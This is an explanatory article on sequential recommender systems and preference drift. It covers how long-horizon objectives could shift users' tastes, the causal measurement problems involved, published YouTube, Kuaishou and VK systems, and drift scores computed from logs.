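# Sequential recommendation and preference drift: whether algorithms steer users over many steps, and how this is measured

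## How recommending over many steps differs from ranking one list

Recommender systems, which are used by video sites, music services, online shops and social networks, pick a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Engineers usually treat this as a ranking problem. They estimate how likely the user is to respond to each item, sort the items, and show the top of the list. This approach, called single-slate recommendation, takes the user's tastes as given. But users come back, often several times a day, and last week's recommendations may have changed what they choose this week. The system then learns from the changed choices, in a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. Researchers disagree about whether this loop changes people's tastes, by how much, and how much of the change would have happened without the algorithm.

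*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the basic terms precisely. At each step, a user sees a slate, the list of items on the screen, and chooses something from it. The recommender policy is the rule that maps the history of slates and choices to the next slate. Engagement covers the responses a platform can log, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Preference is the disposition that makes the user choose some items over others, which logs do not record. Carroll and colleagues represent it as a vector (a list of numbers) used to compute how much the user values any item at that moment. The vector has a time index because it can change, and any such change, whatever its cause, is preference drift. Inferring preferences from clicks requires a choice model, an assumed formula for the probability that someone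 with given preferences picks each item on a given slate.

A user's state includes their preferences and anything else about them that affects later behaviour, such as mood or beliefs. Engineers also use "user state" in a narrower sense, for a vector that a model computes from the user's click history. This vector summarises the clicks and may describe the person poorly.

### Two things that go by the name "sequential"

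In much of the literature, sequential recommendation means prediction. *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is to estimate the probability of each possible next item from the ordered list of items a user has interacted with so far. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the item the user actually took next, summed over all users and all positions in their histories. At serving time, the model usually compresses the ordered history into a user vector, scores every candidate by multiplying that vector with the item's own, and sorts the scores, as described in *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026). Although the input is a sequence, the target is a single response, and the training objective doesn't include a recommendation's later effects on the user. Researchers therefore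 call such objectives myopic.

The other meaning, long-horizon recommendation, concerns what the system maximises, which is the expected total reward over many steps. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. YouTube, Meta and others have worked on recommenders of this type. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to music. The state is the listening history, the action is the next track, and the reward is one point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user played. The goal is to maximise the expected total over a session, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. Not all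 recommenders that use reinforcement learning have this goal. Matveev and colleagues point out that two systems in production, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it mainly to make one model agree with the platform's existing ranker, which leaves long-term reward out of the objective.

A recommender trained to maximise reward over many steps can gain by changing its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues observe that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because the catalogue holds more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A policy that moves users towards those tastes earns more reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same incentive for any system scored on predicting clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier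 to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive did not exist, and pursued if the learner engages in the behaviour. Training only for immediate reward usually hides the incentive, but they note that the behaviour "may still occur incidentally".

Some developers want to shift users' preferences. *ProRL* (2026) is a training method for "proactive" recommendation, in which the platform chooses a target item and the system builds a path of intermediate items towards it. To interest a science-fiction fan in comedy, the system might recommend *WALL-E* and then *Zootopia*. One part of the reward depends on how likely the user is to accept each item along the way, and the other on how much the whole path raises the chance that the user accepts the target.

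### A user, two items and ten steps

Suppose a slate has room for one item and the system must choose between A and B. The user clicks A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. Each showing of B raises the user's probability of clicking it by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.8, while A stays where it is. A system that fills one slate should show A. The running totals of expected clicks under two fixed policies look like this:

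| Step | Chance of a click on B under always-B | Total clicks, always-A | Total clicks, always-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The two policies have equal total clicks after three steps, and always-B is two clicks ahead after ten because it doubles the user's interest in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, always-B still leads, by about 4.3 to 3.3, and it stays ahead of always-A for any factor above roughly 0.52. At a factor of zero, the myopic case, always-A wins.

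No mixture of A and B does better over ten steps than showing B every time. Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study repeated choices among options whose payoffs grow. They restate a 2016 theorem: if each option's payoff never falls and changes only when that option is selected, the best policy is to pick the option with the largest total over the whole horizon and never switch. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) states the rule in terms of averages, which here are 0.7 for B and 0.5 for A. The theorem assumes that the chooser knows the payoff curves in advance. A real system can discover that B improves only by showing it while its payoff is still lower than A's. Metelli and colleagues prove that without some restriction on how payoffs grow, such as growth that never accelerates, no learning method can avoid losses proportional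 to the number of steps. B's growth in the example never accelerates.

A myopic system always shows whichever item is currently more likely to get a click. Left alone, it shows A forever. But suppose a test, a promotion or a random trial happens to show B twice. After the first showing, the two items tie at 0.5. After the second, B is at 0.6 and the system switches to it, and each further showing moves B towards 0.8. If the two chance showings come at steps one and two, the user's history is identical to the history under always-B, with the same total of seven expected clicks. Nobody planned this change, but the record of what the user saw and did can't distinguish this system from one designed to increase the user's interest in B.

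The accident depends on how the system estimates click rates. A system that averages all past clicks on B would estimate B's click rate at about 0.45 after two showings and keep recommending A. It would need four showings before the average passed 0.5. Systems that weight recent behaviour heavily switch to B sooner.

A field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform, whose ranker scored each video by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, comes close to this in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2022 the platform gave a random tenth of its users a small boost for videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one such video, while feeds ran to about 400 videos a day. During the campaign, late-night use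 was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The boosted group's feeds had also changed, with more games, anime and sport and less news and reading.

Luo and colleagues think many users already liked this sort of content, but the system had shown them too little of it to find out until the boost supplied the evidence. They do not think one sleepy celebrity changed anyone's taste. Clicks rise whether recommendations create a taste, as they do for B in the ten-step example, or reveal one that users already had, as in this explanation.

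The example's assumption that exposure increases liking has some support in psychology, though the size of the increase is invented. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on this "mere exposure" effect. In one experiment, each extra showing of a product image raised ratings of its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the showing drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. The paper also reviews the opposite effect. In another experiment, three 15-second looks at a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Where repetition tires people, the greedy policy can fail in a different way. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) gives a case in which the system gets more total reward by resting the favourite for one step,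 just before the end, so that its appeal recovers. Planning ahead helps in both cases, but building up a taste helps only when exposure increases liking.

### The half of the comparison that nobody sees

An induced preference shift is the part of the drift that the recommender caused. As an equation:

*induced shift = drift under the policy − drift under the baseline*

The baseline is whatever condition represents the absence of the algorithm. Under always-B, the user's probability of clicking B rose from 0.4 to 0.8, a drift of 0.4. If it would have risen by 0.1 anyway, perhaps because friends had taken up B, the recommender induced a shift of 0.3. If it would have fallen by 0.1, the induced shift is 0.5. A user whose tastes do not change may therefore have been steered a good deal, if the steering cancelled a decline. Metelli and colleagues call an option "rested" if it changes because someone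 selects it and "restless" if it changes with the passage of time. Actual tastes presumably change in both ways.

Each user gets either the policy or the baseline, never both, so the policy's effect can only be estimated by comparing groups. Spotify does this for single recommendations. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a holdback, in which the service withholds a small random share of the recommendations it would otherwise have made, to estimate whether users would have streamed the content anyway. The team then trained a model to skip users who would probably have found the content themselves. In a test on millions of users, this cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%, with no statistically significant change in listening to recommended content (−0.37%). The team concludes that about 93% of its recommendations bring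 listening that would not otherwise occur. That is a generous reading, because the engineers tuned the cut-offs to meet a target for fewer recommendations, and the 7% partly reflects that target.

The Spotify work also shows how easily the subtraction goes wrong. The service counted a stream after a recommendation only if it came within minutes or hours, but it gave the holdback group two days, because people who find music on their own take longer. The two counts measured different things, so Vlontzos and colleagues did not subtract one from the other. A study of drift also needs comparable measurements for both groups, but over weeks or months and for an outcome that is much harder to measure than a stream.

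Measuring induced shift also requires a defensible baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Leaving aside the natural rise, always-B induces a shift of 0.4 compared with a feed that shows only A. Compared with a feed that picks A or B with equal probability at every step, it induces a shift of roughly 0.02, because the random feed alone raises the taste for B to about 0.78 on average by the end. Both figures are correct, since they use different baselines. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender as their stand-in for natural change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds up the distance between preferences under a candidate policy and under a baseline over the whole period, and treats the right baseline as varying with a person's culture and stage of development.

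Random assignment on a live platform supplies both terms, at least as group averages, but the groups affect each other. The recommender trains on everybody's clicks, so the control group's feed reflects some of what it learned from the treated group. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), from the games platform Roblox, describes a related problem. A new policy tested on a few users still depends on the old policy's training data and on creators who cater to the old policy. In the paper's example, a redesigned thumbnail twice showed no significant effect in tests before launch and a positive effect afterwards. The paper reports no magnitudes, and other things may have changed between the tests and the comparison made after launch.

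*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorted 144 articles by whether the data came from real users or simulation, and whether the researchers compared groups that got different recommendations. Real data without such a comparison gives only the first term of the equation. A simulation can give both terms exactly, since the researcher can run the same artificial user twice with different recommendations, but its users think and behave as the researcher programmed them to.

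### What else could have moved the user

Five other explanations compete with the algorithm whenever someone's behaviour changes.

The simplest explanation for a feed dominated by one topic is self-selection. People search, subscribe and follow, so a feed full of chess may belong to someone who went looking for chess. Matveev and colleagues separate these "organic" events from responses to recommendations, which is possible only if the log records where each click came from.

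Tastes also change as people age, move house and get bored of things. Outside events, such as an election or the release of a new phone, change what many users want at once and what the platform promotes in the same week. A control group observed over the same period lets researchers separate both kinds of change from the effect of a new algorithm, which they cannot do by comparing one group before and after the algorithm changes.

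The fourth explanation is that users leave. Suppose a platform has 100 users, half of whom click political videos with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If 25 of the less interested users quit, the average among those who remain rises to 0.6, although no one's click probability has changed. Krueger and colleagues formally distinguish a shift in who the users are from a shift in what a given user wants. A recommender may well have caused the departures, so this can be an effect of the algorithm, but it is not a change of preference.

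Finally, the logs come from an earlier recommender. Chaney (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, calls this algorithmic confounding and notes that a test on such logs favours new systems that resemble the old one. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, show how the error arises. If a user sees ten films and clicks one, a model that learns only from clicks treats the other nine as unwanted, along with the thousands of films the user never saw. In the ten-step example, the logs of a system that always showed A contain no information about the user's taste for B. The usual correction gives more weight to clicks on items that the system seldom showed. This requires the probability that each item was shown, which has to be estimated if there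 is no record of what users saw.

Retraining on such data makes the problem worse. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers on Amazon data with recommenders that were retrained periodically. Each shopper's purchases became more varied, but those of the population as a whole became less varied. Under some algorithms, shoppers also grew more alike.

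### Exposure, behaviour, preference, attitude

"The algorithm changed people" can refer to a change in any of four things, and studies differ in which one they measure.

Exposure is what the system shows the user, and changing it can change the user's behaviour even when the user has not changed. If a feed used to give B 20 places in every 100 and now gives it 40, and the user clicks on half of the B items throughout, clicks on B double from 10 to 20. Luo and colleagues separate exposure from users' response to it by writing the number of videos played as the number recommended times the conversion rate, the share of recommended videos that people went on to watch. The recommended share rose most in categories close to celebrity content. The conversion rate rose almost everywhere, with no significant relation to that closeness, which they interpret as a sign that the system had become better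 at picking videos within each category. They acknowledge that a stronger general attachment to the app would produce much the same pattern.

A higher conversion rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a user's preferences have changed. To claim that they have, a researcher must hold the slate fixed or correct for it with a choice model, and the correction is only as accurate as the model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" stand for whatever drives choice at the moment, which may have little to do with what a person wants over the long run. For example, someone can click on gossip every night and wish they didn't.

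Political attitudes are a person's views of a party, a policy or an opposing group, and researchers usually measure them by asking. Clicks are a poor guide to them, since people watch opponents in order to jeer at them, and a headline that someone scrolls past can still leave an impression. Terms are used loosely here too, and Pappalardo and colleagues count at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature. Researchers can measure only exposure with a bot that watches videos, because it has no tastes to change. Platform logs also record behaviour. To measure attitudes, researchers have to survey users, preferably both before and after exposure, and survey a comparison group as well.

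## Recommenders trained on long-term reward at YouTube and other platforms

Google has published two accounts of YouTube recommenders trained on long-term reward and tested on live traffic. Both are several years old, but they describe the training step by step and what each test compared.

### Learning from another recommender's logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel et al., 2018) describes a model that nominates videos from a corpus of millions. It is one of many such models at YouTube, and a separate ranker orders their nominations for the homepage and the panel beside each video. The state is a vector that a neural network updates after each event in the user's history, and the action is the video to recommend. The reward depends on what the user does with the video and is zero if they ignore it. Training credits each recommendation with its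 own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow over a window of 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" reward in this system covers less than a day.

The training method, REINFORCE, gives every video a probability of being recommended in the current state. It then raises the probability of each video the user responded to, in proportion to the credit assigned to it. The increase is larger for a video that started a long evening of viewing than for one the user watched just before leaving.

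REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained chose the videos, but YouTube's logs came from a mixture of older recommenders. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old recommender shows the worst item 18% of the time and the best only 2%. Without a correction, the learner ends up picking the two middling items most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of showing the video and β is the old system's. With this correction, the learner always picks the best item.

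YouTube had no record of β, so the model has a second output that estimates it from the logs. An exact correction would also need the same ratio for every later recommendation in the window. Multiplying many ratios gives very noisy results, so Chen and colleagues keep only the first and cap it at about 20. Dropping the later ratios makes the model worse at long-term planning, because it learns what a video is worth when the old recommenders choose everything after it.

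A second correction accounts for users seeing a page of videos rather than just one. A model trained to pick one item pushes the probability of the top video towards 1 and neglects other good videos. But if the system draws 16 times, a video with a probability of 0.1 on each draw has an 81% chance of making the page. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of draws and π is the video's probability on each draw. When K is 16, the multiplier is 16 for a video the model hardly ever picks, 3.3 at a probability of 0.1, and almost zero at 0.5.

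YouTube tested the changes one after another, for several days each. Serving 5% of users partly random recommendations, and training on their responses, raised viewing time by 0.07%. The π/β correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. It did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that users enjoyed them more. The page correction then raised viewing time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%, which by the same interpretation would suggest less enjoyment. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, each version became the control for the next, so the gains can't be added together.

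The control and test models used the same reward in every experiment, so the gains come from learning better from logs and building better pages. None of the tests compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, which is the more important limitation for the question of steering.

### The value of a page, video by video

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made that comparison with a method called SlateQ. It learns a Q-value, which is the engagement expected from an action now and afterwards. If each action is a whole page, there are far too many to learn about, because ten places and 1,000 candidate videos give about 10³⁰ ordered pages. No log could contain every page even once, and the system has only tens of milliseconds to find the best one.

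SlateQ avoids this by writing the value of a page as the average value of its videos, weighted by the chance that the user clicks each one:

*Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)*

Here s is the user's state, A is the page, and Q̄(s, i) is the total engagement expected if the user clicks video i. The click probabilities come from a choice model that YouTube already had for its existing ranker.

An example from the paper shows why appeal and value must be kept separate. A page shows two videos. Video *a* has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, while *b* and *c* each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Clicking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The chance of each outcome is its appeal divided by the total, so a page with *a* and *b* is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.65. A page with *b* and *c* is worth 2/3, because *a* no longer draws clicks from a better video. YouTube's live system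 used a faster method, sorting videos by appeal times value, which would put *a* first and miss the best page.

The formula assumes that the user clicks at most one video per page and that only the clicked video affects the reward and the user's next state. The second assumption excludes one way tastes might drift, because the mere-exposure effect works on people who see something without choosing it. Ie and colleagues accept that an unclicked thumbnail could arouse curiosity, but expect it to matter much less than a watched video.

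The training data consist of pairs of consecutive homepage visits. The target for a clicked video is the engagement it produced plus the discounted value of the next page the user saw. Because visits can be minutes or days apart, the discount depends on elapsed time, so the next page counts for less the later the user returns. The total covers at most N days, but the paper does not give N.

The live test lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of users. The control was YouTube's production model, which optimised immediate engagement and had the same network structure and inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective unusually well. Users in the test group had significantly more engagement time per session throughout, though the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart. Ie and colleagues report no measure of what users liked before or after the test.

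In their simulation, each time a user consumes a document, their interest in its topic shifts, usually upwards if they already liked it. Only 6 of the 20 topics are of high average quality. The best long-horizon policy earned 174.6 units of engagement per session, against 166.3 for the myopic policy and 159.2 for random pages, and its users consumed better documents. Ie and colleagues present nudging users towards better topics as one of the trade-offs the system can learn. They report engagement and quality but not how far interests moved, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from nudging.

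### Kuaishou and VK since 2025

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published much of the recent work on reinforcement learning in live recommenders. Its OneRec system replaces the usual chain of models that nominate and then rank videos with a single generative model. *OneRec* (2025) introduced the system, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the version that handled a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main apps. The model represents each video as three codes and generates the codes of the next video much as a language model generates words.

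Training first teaches the model to reproduce which videos users engaged with in the logs, which makes it dependent on the old recommender's choices. Reinforcement learning is meant to reduce that dependence. For 1% of users, the model generates 512 candidate videos, a separate reward model scores each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward model learns from clicks, long views, likes and similar signals, all of which are responses to a single video. Its score doesn't include what the user does afterwards, so the objective is myopic, as Matveev and colleagues observed.

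*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares rewards from a reward model with rewards taken directly from users' reactions. The reward model mostly raised likes and other interactions, while real feedback mostly raised time in the app. Another Kuaishou project, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), comes closer to a long-term reward because it assigns value to a user's continuing relationship with a creator.

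| System | Live test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | 1% of main traffic, against the older multi-stage system | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | One week, 5% of traffic | Time in app +0.54% (Kuaishou) and +1.24% (Kuaishou Lite); seven-day retention measure +0.05% and +0.08% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Against the previous OneRec | Time in app +0.467% (Kuaishou) and +0.741% (Kuaishou Lite) |
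| User–author value | 20% of short-video users, November to December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |

The user–author paper says that a retention gain of even 0.02% reflects millions of additional active users, but a 0.02% gain in a single week would add a million people only on a platform with 5 billion users. Retention does matter to Kuaishou, however. *PIT* (2026), which tests a new way of coding videos against OneRec-V2 over 24 days, names time in the app and seven-day retention as its main measures. In the OneRec work, engineers check retention after training, and the reward comes from responses to individual videos.

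According to an announcement on the Russian website Mirtesen, AI researchers at VK, a Russian social-media company, have found a way for classic recommenders to account for a recommendation's influence on the user's later preferences. The announcement doesn't name a paper, but the description fits the music recommender of Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at AI VK. They train on five billion logged interactions and, unlike Chen and colleagues, correct for up to ten successive recommendations.

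To evaluate the new recommender without a live test, Matveev and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a listener would like a track and how much of it the listener would play. Combining these predictions with the logs, they estimated that the new recommender would earn 0.631 points of reward per session, compared with 0.618 for a model trained only on tracks that people liked or finished and 0.605 for one trained to predict the next track. The logged sessions earned 0.586. A different estimator put the new recommender at 1.468, two and a half times what the logged sessions earned. Matveev and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating and capping the correction.

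The system can also simulate several eight-track sessions and recommend the first track of the most promising one. This raised predicted reward for every model the researchers tried, but they acknowledge that the same model both chose and graded the sessions. In this work, an effect on "later preferences" means a change in predicted likes and listening once a track has joined the user's history. The prediction can change whether the track altered the listener's taste or only gave the model more information about a taste the listener already had.

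### Three explanations for the same gain

The live results cover viewing time, time in the app, videos watched and retention, but not preferences. At least three processes could raise all four measures. Suppose a platform shows each user an average of ten cooking videos a week, and after it introduces a new recommender, the average user clicks on six of them instead of four.

| Explanation | Under the old recommender | Under the new recommender | Would users now respond differently to the same videos? |
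|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Everyone gets ten; half the users click 60% of them and half click 20% | The keen half get twenty and the others none | No |
| Exploration | Everyone gets ten recipes and clicks 40% | Everyone gets ten baking contests, which they would always have clicked 60% of the time | No |
| Changed interests | Everyone gets ten recipes and clicks 40% | Everyone gets ten recipes and clicks 60% | Yes |

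The platform's totals are the same in all three cases. Detailed logs would help because they show who got which videos. But someone who clicks on a baking contest video for the first time may have always liked baking contests or may have only just started to.

Engineers and economists usually cite better prediction as the explanation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, uses a choice model to estimate how much engagement the company's recommender adds over alternative algorithms and how much of that comes from targeting, or matching titles to the right people. It presents this as an effect on what people choose. Studies like this can estimate the value of the matching, but finding out whether people's tastes had changed would require measuring the same people repeatedly.

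YouTube's random recommendations fit the second explanation. So do the π/β correction, which promoted videos the old system had neglected, and the sleep-video experiment as Luo and colleagues interpret it. They argue that an effect that outlasts the boost must come from the system's updated estimate of the user's interests. Their model leaves out the possibility that the user changed, which would also produce a lasting effect.

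People often support the third explanation by citing a remark by Minmin Chen, the first author of the YouTube paper. The New Statesman reported that Chen told a conference in 2019 that the new algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state", in contrast to recommending familiar content. An engineer may use "state" to mean only the model's state vector, which changes whenever someone watches something new, though to a general audience the remark sounds like an admission of changing people's minds. The remark is compatible with all three explanations.

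The training objectives make deliberate long-range steering more plausible in some of these systems than in others. OneRec's per-video reward doesn't count the later engagement that a new taste might bring. Chen and colleagues' system uses a window of 4 to 10 hours, which is too short to reward developing a taste that takes weeks to form. SlateQ counts engagement on later visits, up to a limit of days, which puts it closer to the conditions in which simulated recommenders have learned to change their users. Even with a short window, tastes can shift by accident, as they did in the ten-step example.

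## Drift scores computed from users' logs

Several 2026 papers on recommendation quantify preference drift, which the live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou did not do. The researchers calculate drift scores from the records that recommenders train on, such as purchases, ratings and clicks, and most use the scores to predict a user's next choice more accurately. Such prediction doesn't require knowing why someone's behaviour changed, and none of the scores separates the recommender's influence from other causes.

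### Three scores from Amazon reviews

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) describes a recommender designed to follow how each person's shopping changes. The data are Amazon reviews of electronics and of clothing, shoes and jewellery, written by about 99,000 people with at least five reviews each. Bae divides each person's history into calendar months and calculates three scores per person.

The category score compares the mix of product categories in one month with the mix in the next. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are:

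*JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log₂ [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂ [Q(c) / M(c)]*

P(c) is category c's share of the first month's reviews, Q(c) is its share of the second month's, M(c) is the average of the two, and the sums run over all categories. The divergence is 0 if the category shares are the same in both months and 1 if the months have no category in common. Suppose a shopper reviews three gadgets and one shirt in March, then one gadget and three shirts in April. Each category's average share is 0.5. March's sum is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189. April's sum is the same, so the divergence is about 0.19. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.43 here. Bae gives no formula, and the reported scores, which are out of 1.0, fit either version.

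The rating score is the variance of a person's average star rating from month to month. Someone who averages 5, 5 and 2 stars over three months scores 2. The novelty score is the share of a month's items that the person had not reviewed in any earlier month. Bae rescales each score so that the lowest-scoring person in the data gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1, then averages the three. This average ranks people within one dataset, so a 0.7 on Amazon can't be compared with a 0.7 on a music service.

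The average category divergence was 0.795, and 92.2% of the items in a typical month were new to the person. Bae concludes that preferences change substantially for nearly everyone, but someone with perfectly steady tastes can also score highly. A shopper who likes gadgets and clothes equally and reviews one item a month would average 0.5, because two neighbouring months match half the time, scoring 0, and differ half the time, scoring 1. If the shopper likes ten categories equally, the average is 0.9. With two categories and two reviews a month, it drops to about 0.28, because larger samples vary less. Bae's users have 5.7 active months on average and may have as few as five reviews, so many months probably contain only one or two. Shuffling each person's reviews across their months and recalculating the score would show how much of the 0.795 comes from small samples. The share of new items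 is also a weak sign of changing taste, because few people review the same product twice.

Modelling drift did little to improve prediction. Bae measures accuracy by how high the right item appears in the top ten, and MEMOIR scored 0.0643 against 0.0641 for UniSRec, its strongest rival. Versions of MEMOIR trained without the parts that teach it to follow a user's direction of change scored 0.0642 and 0.0644. When Bae sorted users by drift, MEMOIR ranked items better than UniSRec for the quarter who drifted most and the quarter who drifted least, but worse for the half in between. Bae has no confirmed explanation for this. High-drift users were not consistently harder to predict. SASRec, a standard model, did better on high-drift users than on low-drift ones, while UniSRec did better on low-drift users.

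### Cutting a long history into stages

Drift can also help determine how a model summarises a user's past. Processing the full history takes a lot of computation, and old items can make predictions less accurate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, tested one existing method on shopping data from Taobao and found that its accuracy fell by a third when they lengthened the history from 100 items to 1,000.

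The DRIFT model identifies points where a user's interests seem to have changed. For each item, it calculates how much and in what respects it differs from the previous item, how much time has passed, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the category mixes just before and just after. A small neural network turns these signals into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a new stage is to begin there. From these scores and the length of the history, the model estimates how many stages the user has been through. It then condenses each stage into one vector and combines those vectors with the most recent items to predict the next item. Across three datasets, adding DRIFT to existing models raised the rate at which the right item appeared in the top 20 by up to 21.6% and cut training time by up to 97.4%.

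The network learns to place boundaries mainly where they improve prediction, with a penalty that favours stages containing similar items close together in time. A boundary could mark a new hobby, a month's holiday or the launch of a new ranker, since splitting the log at any of these might improve prediction.

### The same clicks from different feeds

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) uses "preference drift" to mean a change in the recommended list, not in the user. Gan and Dong gave three language models a user's history of films or music and asked for recommendations, then repeated the request with the same history and one added sentence stating the user's gender, age or both. Their drift score measures how much the second list differs from the first, giving more weight to differences near the top. Language models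 also change their answers when a question is reworded, so Gan and Dong used three rewordings without the personal detail as a baseline. On average, the added sentence changed the lists more than rewording did. For both datasets and all three models, it moved the lists towards items popular with people of the stated gender or age.

If people click on what a changed list offers, their logs change too, and a score calculated from those clicks will show drift. In the example below, two users start with the same feed and the same habits. In April, the first user's feed shifts towards cooking, while the second user's taste shifts towards cooking.

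| | Items shown (cooking / travel) | Share clicked | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, both users | 10 / 10 | 50% / 50% | 5 / 5 |
| April, first user | 16 / 4 | 50% / 50% | 8 / 2 |
| April, second user | 10 / 10 | 80% / 20% | 8 / 2 |

The divergence between five-and-five and eight-and-two is 0.07, so both users get the same score. The score can also miss a real change. If someone's interest in travel halves while the feed doubles its travel items, the clicks stay at five and five, so the score is 0.

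Drift scores can be affected by what Huang and colleagues call exposure bias, the error of treating items a user never saw as unwanted. Bae's Amazon data don't record what the shop displayed to each person, so nobody can tell whether a shopper's category mix changed because their preferences changed or because the shop displayed different items.

### Correcting for what the system showed

Inverse propensity weighting, the usual correction, divides each click by the item's propensity, the probability that the system showed it to that user. Suppose 1,000 similar people use a service that shows film A to 800 of them and film B to 200. A gets 200 clicks and B gets 100, so A looks twice as popular. Dividing by the propensities gives the estimated clicks each film would have received if the service had shown both to everyone: 200 / 0.8 = 250 for A and 100 / 0.2 = 500 for B. By this estimate, B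 is twice as popular.

In the cooking and travel example, dividing clicks by the number of items shown also removes the first user's apparent drift, because that user clicked half of the cooking items and half of the travel items shown in each month. The second user's score still shows drift.

The estimate is right only if the 200 people who saw film B were no keener on it than the other 800. If the system picked them because it predicted they would like B, using information missing from the log, then 500 is too high. The estimate can also be unreliable for rarely shown items. A click on an item with a propensity of 0.001 counts as 1,000 clicks, so a few chance clicks can dominate the result.

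Huang and colleagues add that the probability of exposure changes over time, as new releases arrive and promotions end. A fixed propensity for each item may give too much weight to new items and too little to those currently in fashion. Their time-aware version weights each interaction by

*exp(−μ × gap) / max(s, ε)*

where *s* is the estimated probability that the system showed the item at that moment, *gap* is the time since the user's previous interaction, μ sets how fast the weight falls as the gap grows, and ε is a small floor. With a floor of 0.01, the click in the last example would count 100 times instead of 1,000, which makes the results steadier but under-corrects for the rarest items. Huang and colleagues say that the top of the formula favours recent behaviour. As written, though, it favours an interaction that came soon after the previous one, however long ago both happened.

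They also had no exposure logs, so they had to estimate *s*. For each item a user interacted with, they assumed the system had also shown a similar item, a popular item, and the same item at a slightly different moment. They trained a model to tell these from randomly drawn items and used its output as the propensity. The assumptions are reasonable for an average user. But if the platform had heavily promoted an obscure item to one person, the model would probably underestimate the propensity, and that person's click would get too much weight.

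Adding this correction to a standard attention-based model raised the share of users whose next film was in the model's top ten from 0.495 to 0.556 on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. This is a large gain in prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the weights recover people's real tastes, because the test measures how well the model predicts users' later choices, and the system they were using influenced those choices too.

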